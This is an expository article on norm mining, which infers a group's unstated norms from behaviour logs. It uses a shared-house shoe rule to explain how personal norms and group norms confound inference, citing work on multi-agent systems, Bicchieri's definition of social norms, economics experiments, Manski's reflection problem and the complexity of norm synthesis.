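# Inferring a group's norms from observed behaviour when its members also hold personal norms

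## Personal norms, group norms and what norm mining produces

Norm mining means inferring a group's unstated rules from what its members do, say and punish. It began as a problem for software agents that join a society of other agents without being given its rules. Machines that work among people face the same problem, because people rarely write their rules down.

Suppose ten people share a house with no posted rules. Each time a resident comes in by the front door, a home assistant logs who came in, when, and whether they took their shoes off. After a month, eight of the ten have taken their shoes off nearly every time, and the other two have mostly kept theirs on. The assistant also greets visitors, so it has to work out the house rules. The log alone does not settle whether the assistant should ask a guest to take her shoes off, because the log records only what residents did.

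The eight residents share a regularity, which is a pattern in behaviour, whatever its cause. The floor may be warm and pleasant to walk on in socks, or the eight may have grown up in homes where everyone did this and never thought about it. There may also be a norm, a rule about what somebody ought to do in a given situation. A norm that requires an act is an obligation ("take your shoes off in the hall"), and one that forbids an act is a prohibition ("no shoes on the carpet"). When somebody breaks a norm, others may respond with a sanction, a reaction that penalises the act or omission. In a shared house, that could be a sigh, a complaint in the group chat or a fine for the coffee fund.

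### What a mined norm looks like

A program needs the rule in a form it can apply. The usual form has four parts, and for the shoes they might read:

- Condition: a resident comes in by the front door.
- Act: taking off shoes before leaving the hall.
- Force: obligatory.
- Whom it binds: all ten residents.

In deontic logic, the logic of duty and permission, this is O(x takes shoes off | x comes in) for every resident x, where the bar means "given that".

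The rule is only a candidate norm until someone or something confirms it, and the same month of data would support several candidates. If it rained all month, the rule may hold only in wet weather. It may also bind guests, or bind only the people with rooms upstairs. Each of the four parts can be wrong while the other three are right. Personal norms mostly cause errors in the last part, who the rule binds. For example, several residents may each follow a rule as a personal norm, and the program records it as binding all ten.

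When Savarimuthu, Cranefield and colleagues (2010) studied how agents could identify norms, in *Norm Identification in Multi-agent Societies*, most work on norms among software agents still assumed that a leader or an institution had already given agents the norms. That assumption fails in an open society, where agents come and go and the norms can change after the system is designed. A newcomer that can recognise the norms knows what the society permits and can adjust when it moves to another one.

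The same need arises wherever someone wants to check compliance. *Monitoring norms* (Dastani, Torroni and Yorke-Smith, 2018) surveys how systems detect violations, and gives self-driving cars as an example of growing autonomy raising questions of accountability. A monitor needs to have a norm before it can look for violations, but social norms tend to emerge from interaction within a community and are often not written down.

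### Two stores of norms in one agent

The 2010 design is useful here because it stores personal and group norms separately. Every agent has a personal-norm base of rules it holds from past experience or preference (p-norms), and a group-norm base of rules it has inferred from its own interactions and those it has observed (g-norms). The agents move around a simulated park, where they eat and sometimes drop litter.

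An agent records every event it perceives and separately stores those it recognises as signals, such as another agent yelling or shaking its head. After a signal, it checks both its norm bases for a relevant norm. It may also run an inference routine, which searches for sequences of events that often come before sanctions, and add any norm it finds to the g-norm base. It periodically rechecks its g-norms and deletes those that no longer hold, for instance because it finds no more evidence of sanctions.

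Before acting, an agent can check the planned action against both its p-norms and its g-norms. If it sees another agent break either kind of norm, it may sanction that agent or do nothing, depending on its own goals and personality. A selfish agent may ignore a norm when no enforcer is near, while an altruistic one may punish violators even when doing so leaves it worse off.

Agents also shout to enforce their personal norms (p-norms), which makes a society's group norms harder to infer. In the park example, there is no group norm at the start. A few agents privately think littering is wrong and shout at litterers, and the others learn from the shouting. Savarimuthu and colleagues call the agents who shout norm proposers. An observer who treated each shout as evidence of a group norm at this stage would be wrong, but a group norm might later emerge if enough agents drew the same conclusion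 and acted on it.

A g-norm in this design is also one agent's belief about the group. Two agents that have watched different parts of the park can have different g-norm bases, and both can be mistaken.

The term "personal norm" covers two different things, which the design should distinguish more carefully. One is a demand that an agent makes of everybody, as in the paper's example of an agent that thinks society should prohibit littering, although the other agents may not share the view. The other is a rule that an agent sets for itself alone. Multi-agent research has long included rules of this second kind. Dastani and colleagues note that Nicholas Jennings wrote in 1993 of "conventions" by which an agent governs when to reconsider its own commitments, and they liken these conventions to personal norms.

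Suppose two of the residents are Ana and Ben. Ana takes her shoes off because she dislikes street dirt near her bed, and does not care what the others do. Ben thinks everyone in the house should take their shoes off, whether or not anyone agrees with him.

| Rule "shoes off in the hall" | Who holds it | Whom it binds | Response when a housemate keeps shoes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group norm | The residents, each expecting it of the others | All ten | Someone may object, and can count on the others to see why |
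| Ana's rule for herself | Ana | Ana | None |
| Ben's demand of everybody | Ben | All ten | Ben may object, with or without support |

In all three cases, the person who holds the rule takes off their own shoes. Ana's rule affects only her own entries in the log. Ben's can also produce complaints, which many mining methods treat as a sign of a group norm. From here on, a personal norm means a rule that one agent holds regardless of what the others expect. Both rules fit this definition, but they mislead an observer in different ways.

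### What makes a norm social

If a g-norm is a belief, there must be some fact about the group that would make it true. In *The Grammar of Society*, the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri locates that fact in what people believe about one another. She rejects definitions based on behaviour alone because they could not distinguish a shared standard of fairness from the habit of brushing one's teeth. She brushes her teeth whether or not she expects others to, but she would not ask for a salary in proportion to her education if she expected her co-workers to go by seniority.

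The book's opening chapter, *The Rules We Live By*, formally defines a social norm using a rule R, a population P, and a type of situation S in which people's interests conflict but everyone could gain from cooperation. Choosing whether to take shoes off at the door is plausibly such a situation, because keeping them on saves each person a few seconds, but all ten would like a clean floor. R is a social norm in P if a large enough part of P meets two conditions.

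1. Each of these people knows that R exists and applies in S.
2. Each prefers to follow R in S, provided that (a) she believes enough others follow it, and (b) she believes enough others expect her to follow it. For some people (b) has to take a stronger form, in which the others also want her to conform and may sanction her.

Bicchieri calls belief in (a) an empirical expectation and belief in (b) a normative expectation. How many people are "enough" varies with the norm and from person to person.

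The "provided that" clause in the definition distinguishes a social norm from a personal norm, which is unconditional. One could ask each resident whether they would still take their shoes off if all the others kept theirs on and nobody minded. Ana would, but somebody for whom the rule is purely a social norm would not. Catola and D'Alessandro (2021), in *Personal norms in the online public good game*, use the same contrast to measure norms. They take a person's unconditional conviction as her personal norm, and her two expectations together as her belief about the social norm.

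On this account, whether a rule is personal or social depends on the attitude of the person who follows it, not on the rule's wording. "Shoes off" can therefore be a personal norm for Ana and a social norm for six of her housemates, and a report that the house "has" the rule can be true even though Ana's reasons have nothing to do with the house.

A social norm can also exist while hardly anyone visibly complies with it. Bicchieri's example is the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers whom the anthropologist Colin Turnbull described in 1972. They mended leaking roofs at night so that no neighbour could offer help and earn a favour in return, and they hunted alone and in secret to avoid sharing the catch. They avoided situations that would trigger the norms of sharing and reciprocity because those norms were still in force, but an observer counting gifts would have found few and concluded that there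 was no norm.

A group norm does not require private approval either. Bicchieri suggests that many women who wear a veil may dislike it and still wear it because each believes that the others think she ought to. Each may even take the others' compliance as a sign of sincere conviction. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. All ten residents could find the shoe rule silly and keep it for years for the same reason, so adding up personal norms does not yield the group norm.

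### How far personal norms drive behaviour

A mining method could safely ignore personal norms if they had little effect on what people do. Economists have tested their effect in games played for money. Bašić and Verrina (2020), in *Personal norms — and not only social norms — shape economic behavior*, ran a study in two parts; the figures here are from their October 2023 revision. In the first part, 250 people rated every possible move in four games online, on a six-point scale from very inappropriate to very appropriate. They gave two sets of ratings, one for society's opinion and one for their own. They earned €0.30 whenever their rating of society's opinion matched the most common answer. The ratings of their own opinion were unpaid because there is no outside standard to check them against.

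About four weeks later, the same people came to a laboratory in Cologne and played the games, which they had not known they would do. In the dictator game, one player divides €10 with another, who has no say. In a variant, whatever the first player gives is taxed at 40%. In the ultimatum game, the second player can refuse an offer, which leaves both with nothing. In the third-party punishment game, a bystander can pay to reduce the earnings of the player who divided the money.

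The two sets of ratings went together, with correlations between 0.65 and 0.76 depending on the game. Person by person, though, the ratings of a given move differed in roughly half the cases (48% to 56%). That gap made it possible to estimate the pull of each norm separately. Bašić and Verrina assume that person i gets from action a the utility

Uᵢ(a) = V(π(a)) + γSᵢ(a) + δPᵢ(a)

where π(a) is the money she earns, Sᵢ(a) her belief about how appropriate society finds the action, and Pᵢ(a) how appropriate she finds it herself. Both ratings run from −1 to 1. The weights γ and δ measure how much each norm matters to her choice, and a statistical choice model finds the values that best fit what people did.

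When choices stayed private, people's own view of a move mattered more than their view of what society thought of it. The estimates over all four games were 0.933 for personal norms, 0.514 for social norms and 0.443 for each euro. In this kind of model, the ratio of two actions' probabilities is the exponential of their difference in utility. One step up the six-point scale is 0.4 on the range from −1 to 1, so one step on the personal scale makes an action e^(0.4 × 0.933), or about 1.45, times as likely relative to an alternative. One step on the social scale gives a factor of about 1.23. An extra euro gives about 1.56, slightly more than one step on the personal scale.

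In another version of the experiment, players knew in advance that they would have to stand up, give their first names and read out their choices. In the model fitted to both versions, the weight on social norms was 0.371 in private and 0.748 higher in public. The weight on personal norms was 0.895 in private and changed by 0.091 in public, a change statistically indistinguishable from zero. The rise in social weight came from the two dictator games; the other two games showed no significant change. The result still suggests that a log of the hall would be more useful if it recorded who else was present.

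A model with both personal and group norms did better than models with only one in nine of ten comparisons on the Akaike criterion, which rewards fit and penalises extra variables. On the Bayesian criterion, which has a stiffer penalty, it did best in five, and the model with personal norms alone did best in four. Bašić and Verrina also checked whether people were merely trying to look principled to the experimenters. Personal norms still predicted behaviour in a further experiment with 208 people, which included a condition where the experimenters could not link choices to names or faces.

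The study did not randomly assign personal norms, so some other trait could explain both the ratings and the choices. Its measure is also closer to Ben's kind of norm than to Ana's, because participants judged the moves of hypothetical other people. Even so, these judgements predicted the participants' own conduct. In partial contrast, *Distinguishing fast change in social norms and slow change in personal norms* found that only "self-oriented" personal norms predicted later cooperation, and that social norms did not.

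Expectations can affect behaviour even when personal beliefs account for their predictive power in survey data. In *Assessing the effects of pandemic risk on cooperation and social norms*, people's normative expectations no longer predicted their contributions to a group once the analysis controlled for their personal beliefs about what one should give (b = 0.077, p = 0.265). But changing the expectations experimentally had a large effect. The average contribution was 31 points when participants had low empirical and normative expectations. It rose to 42 when they learned that most members gave at least 50, and to 49 when they learned that most members thought one should. The average was 49 whether or not others were also giving a lot, which does not fit well with Bicchieri's requirement that both expectations be present, at least as a description of the average participant.

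Averages hide differences in why individuals cooperate. *Evidence from a long-term experiment that collective risks change social norms* classified 276 participants by their main reasons for cooperating. Of these, 11.6% cooperated mainly because they thought others would, 14.1% mainly because they thought others believed they ought to, and 10.9% gave the two reasons about equal weight.

Other people seem to follow a rule simply because it is a rule. Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo (2025), in *Why people follow rules*, ran four series of online experiments with 14,034 participants. In the baseline experiments, 55% to 70% followed an arbitrary rule even though doing so cost them money. They explain this behaviour by intrinsic respect for rules, alongside incentives, social expectations and concern for others. A resident of the house could take her shoes off every evening purely out of respect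 for the rule, because somebody told her about it on the first day, even if she had no opinion about the floors and no idea what her housemates expected.

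## Why the same behaviour can come from personal norms or a group norm

A resident who takes her shoes off in the hall may be doing so because of a goal, a constraint such as soaked boots, a habit, a personal norm or a house rule. Most people probably act from some mixture of these, and many different mixtures would produce the same log entry. Norm mining involves inferring the mixture from the entry, and often more than one fits.

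This causes errors even in a simulation with a short list of possible norms. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, placed a learning agent among three experienced ones in a game about picking apples and keeping a river clean. The learner watched for 300 steps and estimated which of 68 possible norms the others followed. On average it found 83% of the five real norms, but only 32% of the norms it accepted were real. Some of the false ones were near-duplicates. Others came from the environment. For example, the learner concluded that agents must not move when the river was more than 55% dirty, but regular cleaning kept the river from getting that dirty. The learner also gave a probability of only 0.4 to a real norm, that farmers must pay their cleaners, because the farmers had to run after the cleaners to pay them.

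The learner also assumed from the start that all agents share one set of norms, and it attributed the rest of their behaviour to individual desires. If the three experienced agents had each held the same personal rule, the learner could not have represented that rule as personal.

### Two houses with the same total

Suppose the log holds 20 entries for each of the ten residents, and shoes come off in 160 of the 200. Two very different houses could produce this total. In the lax house, every resident takes their shoes off in 16 of their 20 entries. In the divided house, eight residents take them off every time and two never do.

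Pooling means analysing all members' behaviour together without recording who did what. The two houses have identical pooled data, so a program would report a shoe rule with 80% compliance in both, even though no one in the divided house complies 80% of the time.

If the log keeps names, a program can compare explanations by their likelihood, the probability each one gives to the exact record. The likelihood is a product of 200 small factors, so it is easier to add their natural logarithms. Suppose the record comes from the divided house.

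- **Uniform model.** Every resident complies with probability 0.8 at every entry. The log-likelihood is 160 ln 0.8 + 40 ln 0.2 = −35.7 − 64.4, or about −100.
- **Two-type model.** Each resident is a complier with probability 0.8 or a non-complier with probability 0.2, and departs from type in 1% of entries. The types contribute 8 ln 0.8 + 2 ln 0.2 = −5.0 and the entries contribute 200 ln 0.99 = −2.0, which makes about −7.

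The difference of 93 means that this record is about 10⁴⁰ times as probable under the two-type model as under the other. The 80% in both models comes from the same data used to compare them, which makes both seem to fit better than they do, but the difference is far too large for that to matter.

| Record | Uniform model | Two-type model |
|---|---|---|
| Lax house: everyone complies in 16 of 20 entries | −100 | −188 |
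| Divided house: eight always comply, two never do | −100 | −7 |

The uniform model scores the same in both rows because its likelihood depends only on the total. The two-type model fits the lax house badly because it can only account for each resident's four lapses as 1% errors. Recording names is therefore enough to tell these two houses apart, whichever one produced the record. The two-layer models in a later section build on this comparison.

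### What names leave open

The two-type model describes how the residents of the divided house differ, but not why. The house may have a rule that binds all ten residents, and two of them break it. Or there may be no house rule, and eight residents hold the same personal norm. Both explanations predict that eight residents comply and two do not, so both score −7. Another year of entries would change both scores equally.

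Without a different kind of evidence, the choice between personal norms and a group norm depends on how plausible each was beforehand. That depends partly on how common the personal norm is outside the house. If 20% of people in the town hold it, the chance that at least eight out of ten unrelated residents do is about 1 in 13,000, so coincidence is a poor explanation. If half the town holds it, the chance is 5.5%. If 80% do, because most children there grow up with it, the chance is 68%, and a house with no group norm would usually look like this one.

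These figures assume that the residents came together at random. People often find housemates through friends or relatives, who tend to have similar backgrounds, so a shared personal norm is more likely than calculated.

### Influence and shared causes

Economists face the same problem when they study schools and neighbourhoods. Manski (1993), in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*, asked when observers of a population's behaviour can infer that a group's average behaviour influences its members. He found that they need prior information about each person's reference group, meaning the people whose behaviour might influence that person. Even then, whether they can make the inference depends on how group membership relates to the other causes of behaviour.

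Manski called this the reflection problem. He explains the name in his lecture *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life* (2006) by imagining an observer who sees a person and their mirror image move together. Without knowing something about optics, the observer cannot tell, however long they watch, whether the person moves the image, the image moves the person, or something else moves both.

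The lecture contrasts two explanations for why group members behave alike. With endogenous effects, a person becomes more likely to do something as it becomes more common in the group, for instance because of pressure to conform to a group norm. With correlated effects, members behave alike because they have similar characteristics or live in similar surroundings. A house rule would work through an endogenous effect, while a shared upbringing or a warm floor would produce correlated effects.

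Manski's 1991 working paper of the same title as the 1993 article shows the difficulty in a simple linear model. Applied to shoes, and leaving out the constant term, it says that a resident's expected rate of compliance is

y = βm + γz

where m is the average rate in her house and z is how strongly her upbringing taught her to take her shoes off, from 0 to 1. The weight β measures the influence of the house and γ the influence of upbringing. Averaging over all the residents gives m = βm + γz̄, where z̄ is the average upbringing in the house, and therefore

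m = γz̄ / (1 − β)

Suppose everyone in the house had the same strict upbringing, so that z = 1 for all of them, and the average rate is 0.8. Then β = 0 and γ = 0.8 fit the data, which would mean that residents have no influence on one another. But β = 0.5 and γ = 0.4 fit equally well, and so do β = 0.75 and γ = 0.2. A larger sample would only make the estimate of 0.8 more precise. Economists say that the data do not identify β here.

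Comparing many houses does not help if upbringing is uniform within each house, or if every house has the same mix of upbringings and therefore the same average. The data can identify β only if group membership and upbringing are "moderately" related, in Manski's word, the linear model is correct, and the researcher knows the reference groups. People may also respond to who the others are rather than to what they do, which Manski calls an exogenous effect. For example, a resident might take her shoes off because a housemate has a baby who crawls in the hall. A model with only exogenous effects can fit the same data as one with endogenous effects.

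A careless analysis can suggest strong influence where there is none. If a researcher regresses each resident's compliance on their house's average, across many houses, the coefficient is exactly 1 by arithmetic, whatever the cause of the behaviour. In *The Perils of Peer Effects*, Angrist (2013) warns that people often read the correlation between individuals and their group's average as a causal effect, and calls such estimates "vacuous" when they include no other variables.

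Evidence that members influence each other would still not establish a group norm, because Manski's endogenous effects include imitation and herd behaviour as well as social norms. *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) summarises Bicchieri's distinction between descriptive and social norms. People follow a descriptive norm, such as a fashion, because of empirical expectations alone, while a social norm also depends on normative expectations. Residents may therefore copy each other's slippers without having any rule about slippers.

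The order in which people adopt a behaviour is not enough to show that one influenced another. If Ben starts taking his shoes off in March and Ana follows in April, he may have influenced her, but there are other possible explanations. Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, show that this problem remains even when researchers know each person's name, friends and history. In their example, Ian jumps off a bridge after his friend Joey does. Joey may have inspired him, the two may have become friends because both are thrill-seekers, or the bridge may be collapsing under them both.

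As in the argument about thrill-seekers, suppose Ana and Ben chose to live together because both are fastidious, and nobody recorded this trait.

1. Ben's behaviour last month is a clue to how fastidious he is.
2. Because the two chose each other for being alike, it is also a clue to how fastidious Ana is.
3. Ana's fastidiousness affects what she does this month.

Ben's past behaviour therefore helps to predict Ana's, even if neither affects the other. Adjusting for Ana's own past behaviour does not remove the problem. Researchers can remove it if they observe either the traits that affect behaviour or those that affect who lives with whom. It would also not arise if a housing office assigned rooms by lottery, because traits would then not affect who lives with whom. Otherwise, researchers need strong assumptions. According to *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational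 data* (2017), the available data on social networks are highly unlikely to include enough of the relevant traits.

### Two sets of rules that a newcomer cannot tell apart

Huang, Ruan and colleagues (2016), in *Normative Multiagent Systems*, prove that a newcomer may be unable to recognise a group's norms even with unlimited time. Their example is a market where consumers request goods from producers. A new consumer knows that one of two normative systems, or sets of rules, is in force. Either each producer serves consumers in a fixed, repeating order (the rotation rule), or it serves whoever asked first (the queue rule).

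Now suppose a single producer can supply one item at a time. All the consumers ask for an item at the start, and each asks again after receiving one. Under the rotation rule, the producer serves consumer 1, consumer 2 and so on up to the newcomer, and then returns to consumer 1. The queue rule gives the same order, because anyone who has just received an item goes to the back. The newcomer will see the same sequence of events forever under both rules.

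The result depends on the following assumptions:

- The newcomer knows all the candidate systems, and exactly one of them is in force. The definition of recognition also takes for granted that it can work out which sequences of observations each system allows, and compare them with everything it has seen so far.
- The norms are hard constraints, so no agent ever does anything they forbid.
- The newcomer has only a partial view. It sees which consumers currently have a request with the same producer as itself, but it cannot see the norms or whose turn it is.
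- Under the rotation rule, the producer adds the newcomer to its order on seeing it.
- The consumers' opening requests, which arrive together, enter the queue in the same order as the rotation. The paper does not state this separately, but the sequence in its proof requires it.

The proposition is that at least one such market exists, not that every market is like this. In that market, the newcomer is not guaranteed to recognise the system eventually, and in fact no possible course of events would let it do so.

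In this example, the complete sequence of requests and deliveries is the same under both rules. A newcomer who could see all of it would still be unable to tell the two rules apart as long as the producer's rule stayed hidden, so the partial view is not really the cause of the failure.

The newcomer can tell the two rules apart in a situation where they lead to different events. Huang and colleagues next let the newcomer cancel its request and ask again. Under the queue rule, it then loses its place, while under the rotation rule its turn still comes directly after the last of the original consumers. By cancelling and asking again at least twice, the newcomer can find out which rule is in force. It might never do this, so recognition is possible but not certain. If the rotation moves forward two places at a time instead of one, the newcomer will eventually recognise the system whatever it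 does.

A designer can check in advance whether recognition is certain. The procedure runs the system in force alongside each alternative, keeps only the steps that would look the same to the newcomer, and searches for a pair of runs that can continue this way forever. If it finds one, recognition is not certain. This check takes polynomial time, so the work grows manageably with the size of the system. Checking whether the newcomer has any way to find out which system is in force is PSPACE-complete, and nobody knows an efficient general method for such problems.

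Both rules in the market are group norms, so the proof does not directly cover the choice between a group norm and a shared personal norm. But here too, a longer log cannot distinguish two explanations that predict the same entries. The assumption that norms are hard constraints, which nobody can break, also does not fit the divided house. Under that assumption, the first resident to walk in with shoes on would prove that no rule bound all ten. People do break norms, so the two who wear shoes inside do not settle whether such a rule exists. Huang and colleagues suggest modelling breakable norms by attaching a penalty to each forbidden action, but leave this to future work.

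Seeing only some of a group's actions can also make the group look more compliant than it is. Criado and Such (2015), in *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability*, describe three robots that must not enter an occupied office, and a monitor with cameras in only some of the corridors. Two robots break the rule by using corridors without cameras, and the monitor detects no violation. Criado and Such propose reconstructing the missing moves. For example, if a camera records a robot leaving an office, the robot must have entered it earlier.

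### Evidence that separates the explanations

In a 1991 paper, Manski names three sources of evidence about social influence: experiments that randomly assign people to groups, people's own explanations of their actions, and records of behaviour. He concludes that behaviour alone is too weak to support strong conclusions. However, some behaviour is much more informative than a count of compliant entries, because the competing explanations make different predictions about it. The table compares three explanations for the eight residents who take their shoes off.

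| What the observer sees | House rule | Same personal norm | Warm floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone keeps their shoes on | Others may object | No objection, unless someone demands the rule of everybody | No objection |
| A resident is alone in the house | Compliance may fall | No change | No change |
| Taking shoes off becomes unpleasant | Many still do it | Many still do it | Most stop |
| A newcomer arrives who is used to wearing shoes indoors | Changes after seeing others or hearing an objection | Keeps her own habit | Changes after trying the floor |
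| A resident stays with people who wear shoes indoors | Keeps shoes on | Takes shoes off | Depends on the floor there |

**Reactions to breaches** are informative because an objection is a sign that someone expects others to follow the rule. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan point out that sanctions are both evidence that a norm exists and a motive to follow it. But some people, like Ben, object because of a personal norm, so it matters how many different people object (the arithmetic is in a later section). The offender's response matters too, since someone who apologises at once probably already knew the rule. If nobody ever breaks the rule, the lack of reactions isn't evidence for or against a group norm.

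Behaviour in private helps distinguish personal norms from a group norm, because other people's expectations should matter less without an audience, while a personal norm should matter just as much. Bašić and Verrina's experiment fits this, since making choices public led people to give more weight to social norms, with no measurable change in the weight they gave to personal norms. A fall in compliance when people are alone is therefore good evidence of social pressure.

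Steady compliance in private is weaker evidence against a group norm. In the experiments by Gächter and colleagues, most participants followed an arbitrary rule to wait at a traffic light on a screen, even though they sat alone, jumping the light hurt nobody, and waiting cost them about half of what they could have earned. When other people judged the task, 90% thought that most would see breaking the rule as somewhat or very inappropriate. Participants may have brought such expectations with them even though nobody could identify them. In the shared house, residents who know about the home assistant are also never entirely unobserved in the hall.

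**Compliance against one's own interests** makes taste and convenience less likely explanations. If the heating fails and a resident still crosses the cold hall in her socks, a warm floor can't be her reason. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's agents similarly infer norms from actions that seem to go against an agent's own interests. But people will act against their interests to follow personal norms as well as group norms, so this evidence shows that there is probably a norm, but not whose it is. It also doesn't rule out habit, which can persist through a few cold days.

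**Newcomers who change** are useful because the observer can compare a person with her earlier self. If a newcomer to a house starts taking her shoes off between her first week and her fifth, her upbringing cannot easily explain the change, because it was the same in both weeks. The timing also helps to rule out the floor as the reason, since she would have noticed it on the first day, even if nobody else was at home. Her change does not prove that the house has a rule, because she may have mistaken eight people's personal norms for a group norm, as a mining program can.

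**Different behaviour in another group** is perhaps the most direct evidence of a group norm. A rule for members of the house doesn't apply elsewhere, whereas people keep their personal norms when they move between groups. *Regret, Uncertainty, and Bounded Rationality in Norm-Driven Decisions* (2025) cites online experiments that give some support for this stability, since personal norms continued to predict behaviour as people's expectations of others varied. Relatedly, Cohen-Cole (2004) argues that Manski's problem arises only in the special case where people care about a single reference group, and that a model with influence both within and between groups resolves it.

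The choice of the other group matters, because if Ana also takes her shoes off at her sister's flat, the sister may have the same rule. We would learn more from seeing Ana in a house where everyone else wears shoes and nobody would mind either way.

The assistant's log could show a newcomer's behaviour changing and, combined with the heating records, what residents do on cold days. It cannot show how residents behave alone, because it records arrivals but not departures, so the assistant cannot tell who else was at home. It also does not record complaints or what residents do in other people's houses.

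## Choosing a method from the data and the access available

The choice of a mining method depends mainly on what the records contain and what the system may do to get more evidence. Whoever installs the home assistant could, for example, give it more than a log of arrivals by letting residents file complaints through it or letting it ask them questions.

*Norm mining, identification, and detection* (Alcaraz, Mualla and colleagues, 2026) reviews 35 studies from 2009 to 2024 and sorts their methods by where the evidence comes from. Alcaraz's doctoral thesis, *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), uses the same classification and adds advice on choosing a method, because the norm-following agent he designs needs a supply of norms.

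### How the published methods divide

The classification separates methods in which agents act or communicate from methods that analyse existing data. In the first group, agents can observe others, experiment by trial and error, or communicate with those who already know the norms. Alcaraz and colleagues divide the second group by type of data. Structured data are already coded as symbols, like the assistant's log. Semi-structured data, such as contracts and statutes, have a standard layout and recognisable keywords. Unstructured data include forum discussions and other free text.

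| Kind of method | Source of evidence | Strength | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observing | What other agents do, live or in traces | Breaks no norms | Can miss prohibitions that everybody obeys; confuses personal and group norms in small groups |
| Experimenting | Reactions to the system's own acts | Efficient and fairly simple to build | Breaks norms while learning; misses any norm it never triggers |
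| Communicating | Exchanges with agents who know the norms | Relatively safe | Hardest of the agent methods to build |
| Structured data | Databases and coded logs | Ready for pattern search | Limited to what somebody chose to code |
| Semi-structured data | Laws and contracts | Layout and keywords help to locate rules | Harder to process than coded data |
| Unstructured data | Forum posts and other prose | Can contain norms that members state or hint at | Hardest to turn into symbols; results may not carry over to another community or language |

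The two halves of the classification overlap. Observing methods include those that work from traces of past actions, and a coded trace is also structured data. A log of who did what fits in both halves, so the classification isn't enough on its own to choose a method.

The review excluded work from the human sciences, so it omits the surveys and paid games that Bašić and Verrina used to measure personal and social norms separately, which are among the most direct methods available for human groups. None of the 35 studies used audio or video, and Alcaraz and colleagues count only two that used large language models.

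Six of the studies report no experiments, another 13 tested their methods only on toy examples, and nobody has run all these methods on the same data. The strengths and drawbacks in the table are therefore largely the reviewers' judgement.

### Six questions

1. Are the records structured, semi-structured or free text?
2. Do they name the actors and cover each one repeatedly?
3. Do they show sanctions?
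4. May the system question members?
5. May it act, and risk breaking a norm?
6. Do members hold many personal norms?

An analyst can answer questions 1 to 3 from the records, but the people concerned have to answer 4 and 5. Question 6 is hard to answer before any mining, but for a human group the safe assumption is that the answer is yes.

### The form of the records

Structured records allow the widest choice of methods. A program can count how often people do something, search for sequences of events, or compare how well different norms explain the behaviour. Alcaraz recommends data mining for structured observations. Without them, he suggests using language processing to analyse text or to exchange information with members.

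Methods that find rules by their wording suit contracts and statutes. They recover the written rules, which may differ from the norms the group follows. For example, a tenancy agreement could forbid bicycles in the hall of a house where everyone parks one there. If the data are free-text messages, researchers can code a sample by hand instead of using automatic extraction, which gives them structured data for that sample.

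Finding a norm isn't easy even with structured records. Dell'Anna, Alechina and colleagues (2022), in *The Complexity of Norm Synthesis and Revision*, analysed an idealised version of the task, in which the records are traces (finite sequences of states) already labelled good or bad. The task is to find one conditional norm that every bad trace violates and no good trace violates.

A conditional norm here consists of a condition, a forbidden or required state, and a deadline. A trace violates a prohibition if the condition holds and the forbidden state occurs then or later, with no deadline in between. It violates an obligation if the condition holds and the deadline arrives before the required state has occurred. In the shared house, the condition would be coming in by the front door, the required state would be having shoes off, and the deadline would be leaving the hall.

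Dell'Anna and colleagues give the example of a steep street with a blind corner, where lorries sometimes crash into a barrier at the bottom. Each state records whether a vehicle is on the steep stretch, whether it is a heavy lorry, and whether it is going faster than 15 mph. In the two traces labelled bad, a lorry exceeds 15 mph on the stretch. In the three labelled good, a lorry goes down slowly, a car goes down fast, and a lorry drives fast somewhere else. A norm that forbids a lorry on the stretch to exceed 15 mph until it leaves classifies all five traces correctly. A norm that always forbids lorries to exceed 15 mph on the stretch, with no deadline, does too, so even perfect labels may not identify a single norm.

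Three yes-or-no facts allow eight states. The condition, the forbidden or required state, and the deadline can each be any set of those states, which gives 256 options for each part. There are therefore 2 × 256³, or about 34 million, ways to write an obligation or prohibition. A fourth fact raises the number to about 560 trillion.

Dell'Anna and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-complete. Checking a proposed norm against the traces is fast, but no known algorithm, even one that avoids trying every candidate, finds a norm quickly in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that such an algorithm exists. The proof for prohibitions starts from 3SAT, a well-known NP-complete problem in which the task is to make each variable true or false so that every clause in a list is true. Each clause has up to three parts, such as "x is true or y is false or z is true", and is true if at least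 one part holds.

1. Each variable becomes two states, one standing for true and the other for false.
2. A set of good and bad traces forces the norm's deadline to include exactly one of the two. Choosing the deadline therefore amounts to choosing a value for every variable.
3. Each clause becomes a good trace in which the condition comes first, then the states for its three parts, then the forbidden state. The trace avoids a violation only if one of the three states is a deadline, which happens exactly when the clause is true.

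A norm that classifies every trace correctly exists only if the 3SAT clauses can all be true together, so a fast way to find such norms would also be a fast way to solve 3SAT. The problem is also NP-complete for obligations, for sets of norms, and for making the smallest change to an existing norm.

This result concerns the worst case and perfect classification, and a short log with few facts may not be difficult to handle. It helps explain why a practical method may restrict the form of candidate norms in advance or accept some errors. Sometimes no single conditional norm fits. For example, none can separate a good trace a, b, c from a bad trace a, a, b, c.

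The source of the labels matters even more to the choice of method. In the lorry example, the labels come from an objective, avoiding crashes. The output is a norm that would serve that objective, whether or not any driver follows it, which is norm synthesis rather than norm mining. Finding the norms in force would require labels from the group, for instance based on whether anybody objected.

### Named actors and repeated observations

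If the data don't identify who performed each action, only pooled methods can be used. These can find regularities and sequences that end in a sanction, but they can't distinguish a lax house, where everyone follows a norm loosely, from a divided one, where only some members follow it.

Names help much more when each person appears several times. With one entry per resident, both houses would give about eight compliant entries out of ten. With two entries each, about three of the ten residents in the lax house would have complied once and lapsed once (2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32%). In a divided house where people depart from their type 1% of the time, only 2% of residents would have such a mixed record, so usually none of the ten would. Repeated, named records therefore allow the use of two-layer models, which jointly estimate what each member does and how the members are distributed.

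### Visible sanctions

When the records include sanctions, a program can search for the acts or omissions that tend to come before them. Alcaraz and colleagues regard this as clearer evidence of a group norm than repetition. Because people like Ben object too, the log should record who objected as well as who offended. This approach misses norms that people follow without any punishment.

Prohibitions are the hardest norms to infer when no sanctions are observed. Alcaraz and colleagues call the problem "fundamentally underdetermined from behavior alone". Many of the methods they reviewed treat rarer acts as more likely to be forbidden. But when many actions are possible, most rare acts are simply irrelevant. For example, nobody in the shared house has ever come in through a window, and the residents may never have considered it.

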